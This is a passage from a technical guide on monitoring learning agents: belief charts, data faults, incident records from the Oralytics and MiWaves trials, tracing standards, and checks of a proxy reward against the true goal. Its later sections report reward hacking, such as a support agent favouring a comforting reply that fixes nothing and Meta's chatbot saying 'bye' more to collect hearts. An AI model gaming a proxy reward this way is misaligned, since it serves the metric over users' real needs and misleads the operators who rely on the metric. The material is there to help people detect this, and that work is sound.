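If the agent's posterior is a fair summary of what is known, $k$ has variance $nm(1-m)(N+n)/(N+1)$. Dividing by $(N+n)^2$ gives the variance of the shift, $s^2\,n/(N+n)$. A typical shift is therefore $\sqrt{n/(N+n)}$ times the old standard deviation. This factor is always below 1 and shrinks as old data accumulate.

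The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the whole distribution has moved, including any narrowing. From Beta($\alpha,\beta$) to Beta($\alpha',\beta'$), with $N'=\alpha'+\beta'$, it is

$$D=\ln\frac{B(\alpha,\beta)}{B(\alpha',\beta')}+(\alpha'-\alpha)\psi(\alpha')+(\beta'-\beta)\psi(\beta')-(N'-N)\psi(N')$$

Here $B$ is the beta function and $\psi$ is the digamma function, both of which are included in standard statistics libraries. The shift in standard deviations is easier to interpret, and its sign shows the direction of the change. The divergence is more useful when a posterior covers several linked parameters, because it summarizes the change across all of them in one number.

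Charting each component of the reward separately can change how operators interpret a rising average. A simplified version of the reward for Cursor's Tab gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. Suppose that in 100 situations the model first shows 40 suggestions, of which programmers accept 12, and after an update shows 20, of which they accept 8. Total reward rises from 2 to 3, although programmers accept a third fewer suggestions. The component chart shows that the total rose because rejections fell from 28 to 12. Operators should also plot outcomes that have no weight in the reward, such as whether the problems of the support agent's customers are still solved after seven days.

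### Thirty lost clicks

Suppose the support agent's second batch has 250 selections. With a selection probability of 12%, A goes to 30 customers and B to the other 220. Of the 30 customers who see A, 17 click thumbs-up, but a bug on the page that displays A stops the clicks from reaching the server, so after 24 hours the system stores the default reward of 0 for all 30.

| | Before the update | After a correct update | After the faulty update |
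|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior for A | Beta(23,19) | Beta(40,32) | Beta(23,49) |
| Mean | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Standard deviation | 0.076 | 0.058 | 0.055 |
| Shift in old standard deviations | | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | | 0.07 | 4.7 |
| Thumbs-up for A, predicted and observed | | 16.4 and 17 | 16.4 and 0 |
| Selection probability of A | 12% | 7% | below 0.001% |

The typical shift for this update would be $\sqrt{30/72}$, or 0.65 standard deviations, so a shift of 3.0 is more than four and a half times that. The chance of 30 failures in a row was about one in 13 million under the agent's own posterior. Yet the spread and the number of observations look the same as after a correct update. Operators who split that count into outcomes received and defaults filled in would see 30 defaults and no outcomes received.

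The fault is hard to see in charts that combine the two replies. The agent expected 159 thumbs-up from the whole batch and recorded 143. That gap is only 1.4 standard deviations, because most of the data came from reply B, whose results were as expected.

The mistaken belief can also persist after someone fixes the page. Without a minimum selection probability, the agent almost never chooses A, so it gets almost no data to correct the belief.

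Thumbs-up misspecification produces smooth curves instead. If outcomes match the true rates, A's selection probability falls from 12% to 7% and then to about 4% over the next two updates, and no posterior mean moves by more than about a tenth of a standard deviation. Real data would add some variation within the normal range. The share of solved problems falls from 0.44 in the first batch to about 0.41 in the fourth. Belief charts alone cannot reveal the problem, because the beliefs are accurate estimates of the wrong quantity.

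A sudden step only suggests bad data. If a product update broke the fix that A recommends, A's thumbs-up ratings would also drop sharply overnight, and the agent would be right to update its belief. Bad data can also cause a smooth decline, as when a bug loses a few more clicks each week.

### When a pattern is only chance

Splitting the charts by user group can quickly narrow the search for a fault. If the faulty page exists only in the mobile app, A's thumbs-up fall to zero there and stay normal on the website. But six charts for each of two replies in each of ten groups make 120 curves, and a few will look unusual by chance.

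Chance results can also look more convincing when the agent is learning. Each posterior includes nearly all the data of the one before, so a few lucky outcomes early on can keep a curve high for weeks. The agent then makes fewer of the choices that looked bad, which slows the correction. The curve may be smooth and persistent, and readers may mistake this for evidence that the agent has learned what a particular group needs.

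Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, developed a test for this using data from HeartSteps, whose algorithm learned separately for each of 91 users. Some users' charts suggested that the algorithm had discovered that activity suggestions nearly always helped them. The test compares such a chart with what the same algorithm would produce if there were nothing to discover:

1. Score the pattern. Here the score $S$ is the share of days on which the standardised advantage of sending a suggestion was above zero. The researchers called a user interesting if $S$ was at least 0.9 or at most 0.1.
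2. Fit a model of the user's rewards, then set the effect of suggestions to zero. Keep the user's actual contexts and the variation that the model couldn't explain.
3. Run the learning algorithm 500 times in this simulated world, with new random choices each time, and calculate the score $S^{(b)}$ of each run.
4. Calculate the share of runs that look at least as extreme as the real chart:

$$\frac{1}{500}\sum_{b=1}^{500}\mathbf{1}\{|S^{(b)}-0.5|\ge|S-0.5|\}$$

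A share near zero means that the algorithm's random choices are unlikely to explain the pattern.

Of the 63 users with enough data, 18 looked interesting. For 13 of them, the share was close to zero, so the apparent personalisation was unlikely to be due to chance. The other five charts could easily have come from chance. About a fifth of the simulated trials had more than 18 interesting users, so the total was inconclusive. Ghosh and colleagues then separated the two directions and found that 17 users had charts in favour of suggestions, more than in any simulated trial. Because they made this split after seeing the first result, it is weaker evidence than a comparison planned in advance, but it is worth testing in the next trial.

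The same method can test whether the agent has learned to use a piece of context, if the simulation removes only the difference that context makes. HeartSteps' designers had expected engagement with the app to matter, but only 4 of 43 users showed a consistent difference, fewer than in the simulated trials. The evidence was much stronger for day-to-day variation in a user's step count, where 39 of 60 users showed a consistent difference.

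The toothbrushing trial Oralytics produced a clear example of a misleading chart. In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) plotted the algorithm's estimated standardised advantage of sending a prompt, as it stood after each weekly update. The curve rose steadily for mornings when a participant had been brushing poorly, had received prompts 45% of the time over the past week and had not opened the app the day before. This rise was probably chance, because very similar curves appeared in simulations where prompts had no effect in that situation. For poor brushers in the evening who had received few recent prompts, the real curve moved well away from the simulated ones, which suggests that the algorithm had learned a real effect.

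The result depends on how the world is simulated. In HeartSteps, the test assumed that the algorithm's own reward model had the right form and that rewards didn't drift over time. The reruns also used real sensor data where the live algorithm had used imputed values. A pattern that passes the test is evidence about the recorded reward, which may be a poor measure of what matters. For example, the support agent's growing preference for B would eventually pass easily.

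### From a changed probability back to the conversations

Once a change looks real, operators need to find its cause. After the lost clicks, the identifiers in the log lead there in five steps:

1. Find the first selection at which A's probability was near zero. Its record names the version in force, policy 3.
2. Look up the update that produced policy 3.
3. Group that update's observations by option, outcome and missing flag. All 30 observations for A turn out to be defaults.
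4. Recompute the posterior without the suspect group. Removing 30 failures turns Beta(23,49) back into Beta(23,19), so these observations account for the whole change in A.
5. Follow each observation's link to its selection, and open the trace of that session.

A trace is a timed record of the steps that different programs took to handle one request. Each step is a span, and all the spans share a trace ID. In these sessions, the trace would contain a click in the browser followed by a failed call to the feedback server. In the observation record alone, these sessions look the same as ones where the customer never clicked.

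For a Beta posterior, the fourth step means subtracting the suspect data, but for a retrained model it means training again without that data. Operators can retrain only in the few cases that justify the effort and otherwise start with the observations that had the most extreme rewards. They can often skip this step for an agent that edits its own program, because the update record already lists the complaints or failures that prompted the edit.

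An update draws on hundreds of requests, while an ordinary trace covers only one, so each update needs its own trace with links to the sessions it used. Many teams keep only a sample of their traces or delete them after a few days, which is too soon when an outcome takes a week to arrive. Each selection record should include the trace ID, and teams should keep the trace until operators have checked the updates that used that selection.

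### What the tracing standards cover

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how programs report traces and measurements, so that one company's tools can read another's data. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define common names for what an AI agent does. The April 2026 version lists eight operations, such as invoking an agent, running a tool and retrieving documents, but none for a learning update. The fields for invoking an agent include the conversation ID, the agent's version, the random seed and the number of tokens, but no reward, selection probability or posterior.

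Operators can fill part of the gap by recording the policy version in the agent version field. The conventions also allow custom operation names, so operators can define their own span for an update, but other companies' tools will not be able to interpret that span. The standard item closest to an observation is an event for evaluation results, which Greptime (2026), a database vendor, says was added in version 1.38.

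The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI are not yet stable. The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, still marked them as in development, and had made no official release there by 21 August (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). It is safer to keep the learning records in your own schema and translate them for tracing tools than to depend on field names that may change.

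The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for agents to call outside tools and data sources. When an agent calls a tool that another program runs, the trace breaks off unless the two programs share a trace ID. SEP-414, a finalised proposal, documents how MCP messages carry trace context between the two programs. It reserves the keys "traceparent", which identifies the trace and the calling span; "tracestate", for data specific to a tracing system; and "baggage", for other values to send with the request. mcp.directory's *MCP 2026-07-28* places the change in the protocol version of that date.

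If the support agent looks up a bill through MCP, the lookup can now appear in the same trace as the conversation. SEP-414 defines no fields for rewards or learning updates. A team could put the selection ID in the baggage so that the tool's logs include it too. Whoever runs the tool can read the baggage, so it should not contain customer data.

### Agents without an explicit posterior

A retrained model has no belief curves to plot, so operators have to chart its behaviour. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard for doing this. LEGO-RL trains coding agents on software tasks, with a reward of 1 if a solution passes the tests and 0 otherwise. Its results therefore come from training runs, not deployment.

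The task grid has a cell for each task, coloured by how often the model solves it. Between the first and last rounds of one run, the observed solve rate rose on 1,135 tasks and fell on 471. An average would not show this split. Each rate comes from only eight attempts, so for a task the model solves half the time, the difference between two rates has a standard deviation of 0.25 from luck alone. The median improvement was also 0.25, so a change in one cell is weak evidence of real improvement, but luck can't plausibly explain more than twice as many rises as falls.

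A second panel counts the reasons why attempts ended, such as completion, a timeout or a failure to set up the task. It is the closest parallel to the lost clicks. In one run, the reward on validation tasks fell from 0.556 to 0.150. Du and colleagues traced the problem to task setup, since only 60 of 172 attempts had reached the tests. If the other 112 attempts scored zero, the reward would have fallen to about 0.19 even if the model was as good as before. The system can also re-score attempts that wrongly received a zero, and it keeps attempts that ended in infrastructure failures out of the weight updates.

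The dashboard shows the full transcript of each attempt beside its reward and the reason it ended. In one case, all 1,024 attempts had stopped after a single turn, and the team found from the transcripts that the software couldn't parse the model's tool calls. In another run, the model had deteriorated. Its training reward fell from 0.35 to 0.05, and the average number of turns per attempt fell from 19 to about one. A transcript from late in the run showed that the model was writing commands as ordinary text instead of calling the tool that runs them. A language model drafted this diagnosis, and the researchers checked its claims against the transcripts before accepting them.

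The token probabilities also gave an early warning in that run. LEGO-RL records each token's probability when the model generates it, and the trainer later recomputes it. The two sets of probabilities should agree almost perfectly, but their correlation dropped below 0.95 eight steps before the team stopped the run. Du and colleagues couldn't tell whether the mismatch helped cause the collapse or resulted from it.

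Some of these panels need changes before they suit a deployed agent. Customers rarely send the same request twice, so the task grid has to use the fixed set of contexts from the update records. For an agent that rewrites its own program, the columns can be program versions and the rows can be test cases, including old complaints. The reasons for ending would include a solved problem, a handover to staff, a tool error and a customer who left. The last category needs the most reading, because the log entry looks the same whether the customer left satisfied or gave up.

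## Catching faults in the data and the software

By the time a fault appears in a chart of the agent's beliefs, the agent has already learned from it. Automatic checks can catch some faults earlier, such as a message that fails to arrive or an update that crashes. Oralytics, the toothbrushing trial, ran such checks from September 2023 to July 2024, and its researchers published a detailed record of what went wrong. The trial enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles (an early paper gives 70), and each took part for 70 days.

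### From the toothbrush to the prompt

Twice a day, the Oralytics agent decided whether to send each participant a prompt timed to their usual brushing routine. It took into account the time of day, how well they had brushed over the past week, how many prompts they had received and whether they had opened the app the day before. Its recorded reward was

$$R = Q - C$$

where $Q$ is the quality of the brushing in seconds, capped at 180, and $C$ is a cost for sending a prompt. The cost applied when the participant had received many prompts recently, with a separate charge if they had also been brushing well. It was there to stop the agent from sending so many prompts that people would ignore later ones.

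The data passed through several programs run by different teams. A main controller collected data from the toothbrush and the phone app, passed it to the learning service, and sent the service's choices back to the phone.

| Link | What it carries | How data can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Toothbrush to commercial cloud | Brushing records | Bad docking or a dropped connection; the brush has no storage, so some records are gone for good |
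| App to controller | App use | Malformed data |
| Controller to learning service | Brushing records and app use | Refused requests, late data |
| Learning service to its database | Contexts, choices, probabilities, rewards, posteriors | Dropped connection, full storage |
| Learning service to controller | Schedules of prompts | Controller stops waiting too soon |
| Controller to phone | Schedules of prompts | Participant doesn't open the app, so it doesn't fetch the new schedule |

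Every Sunday, the agent updated a single posterior with data from all participants, so bad data from one person could change the prompts that everyone received. The researchers accepted this risk because each participant supplied only 140 selections. In simulations based on the trial's data, Trella and colleagues found an average brushing quality of 69.7 seconds with the shared posterior and 69.4 with a separate one for each participant. The difference was too large to be chance but still tiny, so separate posteriors would have kept one person's bad data from affecting the others with little loss in brushing quality.

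### Three levels of severity

Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, advise teams to list possible faults before launch and give each a colour:

| Level | Meaning | Example | Who responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Harms participants or the scientific value of the data | Someone gets no prompts for a week; the database fails to save a record | The algorithm's developers get an email and act at once; staff see a prominent warning on the dashboard |
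| Yellow | Stops the agent from learning or personalising properly | A request for sensor data fails; an update fails | The developers get the same email and staff see the warning, but the fix can wait a little |
| Green | Analysts need to know about it later | A restart; a fault in another team's software | The responsible team records the time, the people and selections affected, any fallback used and the fix |

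Once repaired, a red or yellow fault stays on the list as green until someone documents it. The teams should agree before launch who will document what, because the cause of a fault is often in another team's program.

Oralytics sent automatic emails that described the error and stated whether a fallback had run. Staff also checked a dashboard every day. The developers had little time before launch, so staff had to check by hand whether anyone was getting too many or too few prompts.

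MiWaves, the programme to help young adults cut down on cannabis, automated that check. Its trial ran from March to May 2024 with 122 participants aged 18 to 25, who each took part for 30 days. Its agent also made two decisions a day but updated daily. Staff received a daily email summarising each participant's last 14 selections.

The MiWaves alerts were also more specific than the Oralytics alerts. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) lists six yellow alerts for Oralytics and more than 60 for MiWaves. Broad alerts such as "request failed" were quicker to write, but the Oralytics team then spent more time tracing each cause.

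### What the agent did when something failed

Oralytics had three fallbacks, all fixed before the trial:

1. Every morning, the learning service drew up a schedule of choices for the next 70 days. The phone stored the latest schedule it had fetched and followed it if no new one arrived.
2. If the service could not build a schedule in the normal way, it decided on each prompt with a probability of 0.5.
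3. If data were missing or malformed, the service stored the record but left it out of the update.

The agent tailored its choices less to the participant the further ahead it scheduled them. For the first day, it used the participant's current context. For the rest of the first two weeks, it used the latest brushing average and assumed that the participant had not opened the app, since opening it would have fetched a new schedule. After that, it chose with a probability of 0.5. The database kept every schedule with its probabilities and separately recorded the choices the phone carried out. Analysts could therefore find the right probability even when a phone had followed an old schedule.

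MiWaves had no stored schedule. If its agent failed to respond, the controller chose an action with a probability of 0.5. If an update failed, the agent kept using its last policy.

A good fallback turns a red fault into a yellow one, because participants still get a reasonable service while the developers look for the cause. Some red faults have no obvious fallback, such as a failure to save data that the analysis needs. Others are detected too late, since nobody can tell that a participant has had too many prompts in a week until the week is nearly over. Choosing at random is a sensible fallback only when every option is harmless, as it is for a toothbrushing prompt. For the support agent in earlier sections, it would be safer to fall back on reply A, which fixes the problem.

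### Why the probabilities stayed between 0.2 and 0.8

Under ordinary Thompson sampling, the probability of sending a prompt can come very close to 0 or 1. Both trials used a modified version. Let $x$ be the predicted advantage of sending a prompt in the current context. The agent put $x$ through an S-shaped curve and averaged the result over the posterior:

$$p = \mathbb{E}[\rho(x)] \qquad \rho(x) = 0.2 + \frac{0.6}{(1 + c\,e^{-bx})^{k}}$$

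The positive constants $b$, $c$ and $k$ set the shape of the curve. $\rho(x)$ approaches 0.2 when $x$ is very negative and 0.8 when $x$ is very positive.

The limits were mainly there to let researchers measure the effect of prompts after the trial, because estimates from the log are noisy when one option is rare. In a simple comparison of two averages, the variance of the estimated effect is proportional to $1/[p(1-p)]$, where $p$ is the probability of sending a prompt. This is 4 at a probability of 0.5, 6.25 at 0.2 and 101 at 0.01, so researchers would need about 16 times as many selections at 0.01 as at 0.2 to measure the effect equally well.

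The smooth curve also makes a repeat of the trial more likely to produce similar probabilities. The drawback of the limits is that, at least a fifth of the time, the agent takes the action it estimates to be worse.

MiWaves raised a red alert if any probability fell outside the limits of 0.2 and 0.8. The formula can't produce such a value, so an alert would point to a software fault such as a numerical error. It is safer to write this check as "not between 0.2 and 0.8" than as separate tests for "below 0.2" and "above 0.8". A failed calculation may return NaN ("not a number"), which the separate tests would miss because computers treat it as neither below nor above any number.

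An unusual number of prompts is weaker evidence of a fault. If the probability of sending a prompt stays at 0.2, an agent that is working correctly will send none in a week of 14 selections about 4% of the time. MiWaves had a stricter check, triggered when a participant received a prompt in more than 80% of a week's selections. If the probability stayed at 0.8, a correctly working agent would trigger this check about 45% of the time. But neither trial detected an unreasonable number of prompts, so the probabilities probably seldom stayed near these limits for long.

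### Seven incidents in Oralytics

Trella and colleagues list seven incidents that affected the learning service. (They print 2024 for some of the November and December dates, but the trial had ended by then.)

| Dates | Fault | Participants affected | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Service could not read its database | 1 | Probability of 0.5 |
| 16–17 November 2023 | Service down | 23 | Schedule stored on the phone |
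| 17 November 2023 | Service could not read its database | 1 | Probability of 0.5 |
| 25–30 November 2023 | No app data from the controller | 1 | Data left out of the update |
| 15–16 December 2023 | No app data from the controller | 1 | Data left out of the update |
| 24–25 January 2024 | Service down | 24 | Schedule stored on the phone |
| 21 February 2024 | Service could not read its database | 5 | Probability of 0.5 |

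These incidents affected 109 participant-days, about 2% of the trial. The stored schedules covered 94 of them. The developers restarted the service after each crash and had it running again the next day. They also restarted the database after each lost connection, but had not found the cause when they published their account in 2024.

The November failure to get app data was apparently the one caused by a request limit. As more participants joined, the learning service sent more requests per minute than the system allowed, and the controller began to return empty responses. When the service could not read a response, an automatic check emailed the developers, who worked with the controller team on a way to make fewer requests.

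The pilot's 10 participants may have been too few to reach the limit. If the dates match, the fault lasted six days even though the email went out immediately. That delay did little harm because only one participant's data had to be kept out of the updates. The December incident had a different cause, malformed data from one participant, and the two teams corrected the format.

The table leaves out another fault because the learning service was working correctly. Staff noticed on the dashboard that only a small fraction of participants had prompts scheduled. Trella and colleagues explain that the controller had not waited long enough to receive everyone's schedules and had sent blank ones to some phones. The controller team fixed the fault on the next business day, and the learning team documented which participants and selections the fault had affected.

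The researchers classed this fault as green because the learning team only had to document it, but for the participants who got no prompts, it was closer to red. The stored schedule did not protect them, presumably because the phone accepted the blank schedule as a new one. A check on the agent's choices would also have missed the fault, because the agent had chosen to send prompts and the controller had failed to deliver them.

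The phone could have caught the fault with a simple rule to reject any blank schedule and keep the previous one. This rule would be safe because, even if every probability were at its minimum of 0.2, the chance that a 70-day schedule contained no prompts would be $0.8^{140}$, or less than one in a trillion.

### Mix-ups and crashes in MiWaves

On the first day of the MiWaves trial, staff removed some participants who had signed up fraudulently, but did so without updating the learning service. Its list of participants no longer matched the controller's, and it gave one participant a choice meant for another. The developers fixed this within a day by making the controller report who was still active. Comparing the two lists before every round of choices is worthwhile because the messages can look normal even when the lists don't match.

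Time zones caused a less obvious problem. When a participant travelled to another zone and missed a self-report, the controller skipped its scheduled tasks, and the agent received empty or duplicate data. This happened at fewer than 3% of decision points, so the teams did not fix the fault during the trial and instead excluded those data from the updates. The excluded data were not a random sample, so the agent learned slightly less about people who travelled and missed self-reports.

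The empty responses also stopped the agent from updating its record of the time of day, which made the time wrong for all of that participant's later selections. This bug was apparently the reason for the new code version mentioned earlier. The fix took two business days and made the controller send a label with the time of day, so the agent no longer had to work it out from the previous selection.

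The cloud computer also ran low on memory twice, causing the controller to malfunction and the learning service to crash. Ghosh and colleagues blame this on running both programs on one machine without separating them, and recommend giving each its own container with dedicated resources. One crash interrupted a daily update. Because the software had not marked the update as complete, the agent restarted with its previous posterior and updated successfully the next day. The team bought more memory and added a red alert for high memory use, which fired once more before the trial ended.

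### Faults that trigger no alert

An incident list includes only the faults that somebody noticed, and neither trial included planted faults to measure how many the checks would miss. The published papers report some of the largest problems in Oralytics outside its incident list. Because of an engineering fault, the software saved the data of 7 of the 79 participants incorrectly, and the researchers had to leave those participants (9%) out of their analysis. Oralytics had an alert for failed saves, but that alert can't detect a save that succeeds with the wrong contents. To catch such an error, the software has to read the record back and compare it with the original, or run the replay test during the trial.

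Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026) excluded ten participants from the analysis in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* because their phones had gone out of sync with the study's systems and delivered messages outside the 70-day period. They do not say whether stored schedules were responsible. Whatever the cause, a phone that can act without the server needs a fixed stop date.

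They also found a design fault that produced no software error, because the software had followed its schedule. Participants had stated their usual brushing times before the trial, and Oralytics never adjusted the timing of the prompts. Participants brushed before the prompt arrived in 47.6% of the 1,808 half-day periods in which they both received a prompt and brushed their teeth.

Late prompts also affect what the agent learns. If a prompt has no effect on brushing that is already over, nearly half of these selections give the agent no information about the effect of a timely prompt, and it would underestimate how much prompts help. A follow-up randomised trial is testing a system that adjusts the timing of prompts as people's habits change.

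A wrong reward is even harder to detect this way. Suppose the support agent had the same checks and probability limits as these trials. Its thumbs-up data would arrive in the right format, its updates would finish, and the probability of reply B would rise towards 0.8. The upper limit would reduce the harm, because the agent would solve at least 44% of problems, compared with 40% if it always chose B, but it would solve 60% if it always chose A. A check on how often the agent chose B might raise an alert, but it would be just as likely to do so if B were the better reply.

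MiWaves depended on a similar assumption, that more engagement would lead to less cannabis use. Its reward was a score from 0 to 3 for how much a participant engaged with the app and its suggestions. If the assumption was wrong, the agent could learn to increase engagement without reducing cannabis use. The trial collected participants' reports of their cannabis use, but none of its listed alerts compared those reports with the reward.

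## Checking the recorded reward against the intended outcome

MiWaves could only have tested whether engagement was worth increasing by measuring something other than the reward. The same is true of any learning agent, even if its records are complete and its software is reliable.

### Two worlds that produce the same data

In the support example, reply A solves 60% of problems and reply B solves 40%. Imagine a second world with those two rates the other way round, where customers click thumbs-up exactly as often as before:

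| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up rate of A | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Thumbs-up rate of B | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Still solved after A | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Still solved after B | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Better reply | A | B |

In World 2 the thumbs-up reward works well, and the agent is right to drift towards B. The agent behaves the same way in both worlds. Let $a_t$ be its choice for customer $t$, $p_t$ the probability of that choice given the earlier data, $r_t$ the reward (1 for a thumbs-up, 0 otherwise) and $\theta_a$ the thumbs-up rate of reply $a$. The probability of a whole series of choices and clicks is

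$$P(\text{data}\mid\text{world})=\prod_t p_t\,\theta_{a_t}^{\,r_t}(1-\theta_{a_t})^{1-r_t}$$

The share of solved problems does not appear anywhere in this formula, so the data are equally probable in both worlds. By Bayes' rule, the odds between the worlds then stay where they started:

$$\frac{P(\text{World 1}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{World 2}\mid\text{data})}=\frac{P(\text{World 1})}{P(\text{World 2})}$$

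An operator who is 80% sure at the start that A solves more problems should still be 80% sure after a million clicks.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved a general version in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. If the observed reward can differ from the true one in any way, every world has a counterpart in which the true rewards are reversed but the errors keep the observed rewards the same. The agent acts the same way in both, so whatever it gains in one world it loses in the other. If the support agent gives B to a share $b$ of customers, it solves $0.60-0.20b$ of problems in World 1 and $0.40+0.20b$ in World 2, which always add up to 1. It falls short of the best policy by $0.20b$ in World 1 and $0.20(1-b)$ in World 2. The larger of these is at least 0.10, half of the worst possible shortfall, which is also the bound in the theorem. Tossing a coin for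 each customer achieves this bound, so learning from thumbs-up can't give a better worst-case guarantee than a coin toss.

Making an agent treat its observed reward only as evidence about the true reward doesn't help much. Everitt and colleagues constructed tasks in which very few situations had a false reward, and such an agent still did almost as badly as possible because it had no way to learn which situations those were. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021) describes the same ambiguity for an agent that gets no explicit reward and has to learn what the feedback means. The agent's learning objective can have two peaks, one where it interprets the feedback correctly and picks the best policy, and another where it interprets everything backwards and picks the worst, which can be ruled out only with an added assumption.

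### When prior knowledge or odd behaviour gives a warning

The proof allows the reward to be wrong in any way whatsoever, and real operators know more than that. Someone who has worked in customer support probably doubts that reassurance fixes many billing problems. If this person is 80% sure of World 1, the expected share of solved problems is

$$0.8(0.60-0.20b)+0.2(0.40+0.20b)=0.56-0.12b$$

which falls as B's share rises. A chart of the selection probabilities is then enough to justify an investigation, before any outcome arrives. But the warning comes from the operator's opinion. A colleague who thinks most customers mainly want to calm down would look at the same chart and see a success.

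Everitt and colleagues describe two kinds of prior knowledge that would settle the question. One is a source of ratings that the operators know is reliable. The other is a limit on how many sources can be wrong. If at most $q$ of them are, a majority among more than $2q$ gives the right answer. With three separate ratings of each reply and at most one bad source, the operators could take the majority. This requires sources that can fail separately. Thumbs-up clicks, star ratings and thank-you messages all depend on the customer's mood, so they are closer to one source than to three.

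Strange behaviour can also reveal the problem. If a chatbot says goodbye in the middle of a conversation, operators can tell that something is wrong without a follow-up survey. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) trained agents on nine flawed rewards and scored them on the true reward. Some of the flawed rewards, but not all, led to a sudden change in behaviour once the models were capable enough, which operators might notice after upgrading to a larger model. The support agent never does anything strange, because it only sends an ordinary reply more and more often.

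### Why a reward that predicts success can still mislead

Teams often choose a reward because it correlates with what they want. That is a sensible start but weak protection. Suppose the 200 customers in the support agent's first batch divide up like this:

| | Solved | Not solved |
|---|---|---|
| A, thumbs-up | 18 | 4 |
| A, no thumbs-up | 6 | 12 |
| B, thumbs-up | 52 | 52 |
| B, no thumbs-up | 12 | 44 |

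Of the 126 customers who clicked thumbs-up, 56% had their problem solved, compared with 24% of the 74 who didn't click. Thumbs-up is therefore a good measure of success for comparing customers, but not for comparing replies, because B gets a click from 54% of the customers whose problem it leaves unsolved and A from only 25%. Since the agent can choose only its replies, it exploits this difference in clicks, which is unrelated to solving problems.

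*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the reward as a mixture, $r=\alpha q+(1-\alpha)s$, where $q$ is how acceptable an answer really is and $s$ is some other feature that people happen to reward. Training raises $r$ by increasing whichever of $q$ and $s$ is easier to increase. In a simple case from the paper, the reward seems to predict acceptability before training, but training on it makes fewer answers acceptable.

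*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta followed the usual procedure with its Meta AI chatbot. Users could put a heart emoji, called a Love reaction, on a reply. The team confirmed that people who gave hearts more often on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. An increase of ten percentage points in hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of being active. The team then trained a reward model to predict hearts, and across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from live users. This is strong evidence that the reward model could predict hearts, but it doesn't show what a chatbot would do to get them.

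### Five checks from outside the reward

Five kinds of measurement can help distinguish World 1 from World 2. The table lists what each would show after the support agent's first four batches.

| Check | Finding for the support agent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A slower outcome closer to the goal | Solved problems fall from 44% to about 41% | A week's wait, and a survey that many customers ignore |
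| Human audit of a random sample | Many replies comfort the customer and fix nothing | Staff time and access to private messages |
| Count of a specific behaviour | Replies without a fix rise from 80% to about 96% | Someone has to think of counting it |
| Comparison group on a frozen version | The frozen version solves 44%, the learning one about 41% | Some customers get an out-of-date agent |
| Log rescored under another reward | A beats B by 0.60 to 0.40 | Little, if the log contains the other outcome |

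#### A slower outcome

An outcome measured later is closer to the goal because the customer has had time to find out whether the fix worked. In coding, one such measure is whether the agent's edit is still in the program later. Jackson and colleagues report a 2.28% improvement in this measure for Cursor's Composer, along with 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. They don't state whether either measure is also part of Composer's reward, which matters because a measure stops being an independent check once the agent trains on it. It is therefore worth keeping at least one outcome out of the reward permanently.

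The delay is a problem for an agent that changes quickly. If a team releases a version every five hours, as Cursor sometimes does, it will have released 33 newer versions by the time a seven-day outcome arrives. The outcome can still show that the reward is wrong, but it comes from an old version.

Waiting longer also doesn't guarantee a better measure. Companies often use retention, meaning whether people come back, and flattery may increase that too. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people had short conversations with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI. Afterward, 54.6% chose the flattering one as the AI they most wanted to keep talking to. They tended to say that it understood them best or was easy to talk to, and were no more likely to cite useful advice than people who chose another AI.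 A company that checked its thumbs-up reward against retention could find that the two agreed because users liked being flattered.

#### Human audits

In an audit, people read a random sample of conversations and judge whether the agent did what the operators wanted. The sample has to be random because a customer who is wrongly satisfied doesn't complain. The main advantage over any automatic count is that reviewers can notice problems nobody had thought to look for. However, people read slowly, and the sample may miss rare problems. The next section deals with sample sizes.

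Reviewers can also be swayed by the same qualities as customers. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one language model four sets of instructions and randomly assigned about 400 people to the resulting assistants, half to discuss policy questions and half to get feedback on emails they had written. In a separate test, where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the assistant told to put accuracy first stayed correct 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the model without special instructions and 8.7% for a version told to agree with the user. Yet participants found the accurate assistant less respectful and less satisfying than all the others. It didn't lead to better emails, so their low ratings were not clearly mistaken. But a reviewer who scores how pleasant a reply is will mostly give the same ratings as customers. It is better to ask reviewers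 a factual question, such as whether the reply contains a step that would fix the customer's problem, and to show them what happened afterwards if that is known.

#### Counts of specific behaviours

Once somebody suspects a behaviour, counting it is cheap and very sensitive. Meta's team trained three versions of its chatbot, identical except for the weight on predicted hearts, and tested them on live users with at least a million prompts each:

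| Weight on hearts | Change in Love reactions | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

In the data used to train the reward model, replies with "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart, because people tend to leave one at the end of a friendly chat. The most heavily trained version repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. About one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so the 28% rise amounts to roughly 280 extra hearts in a million replies, which would also contain about 20,000 extra goodbyes.

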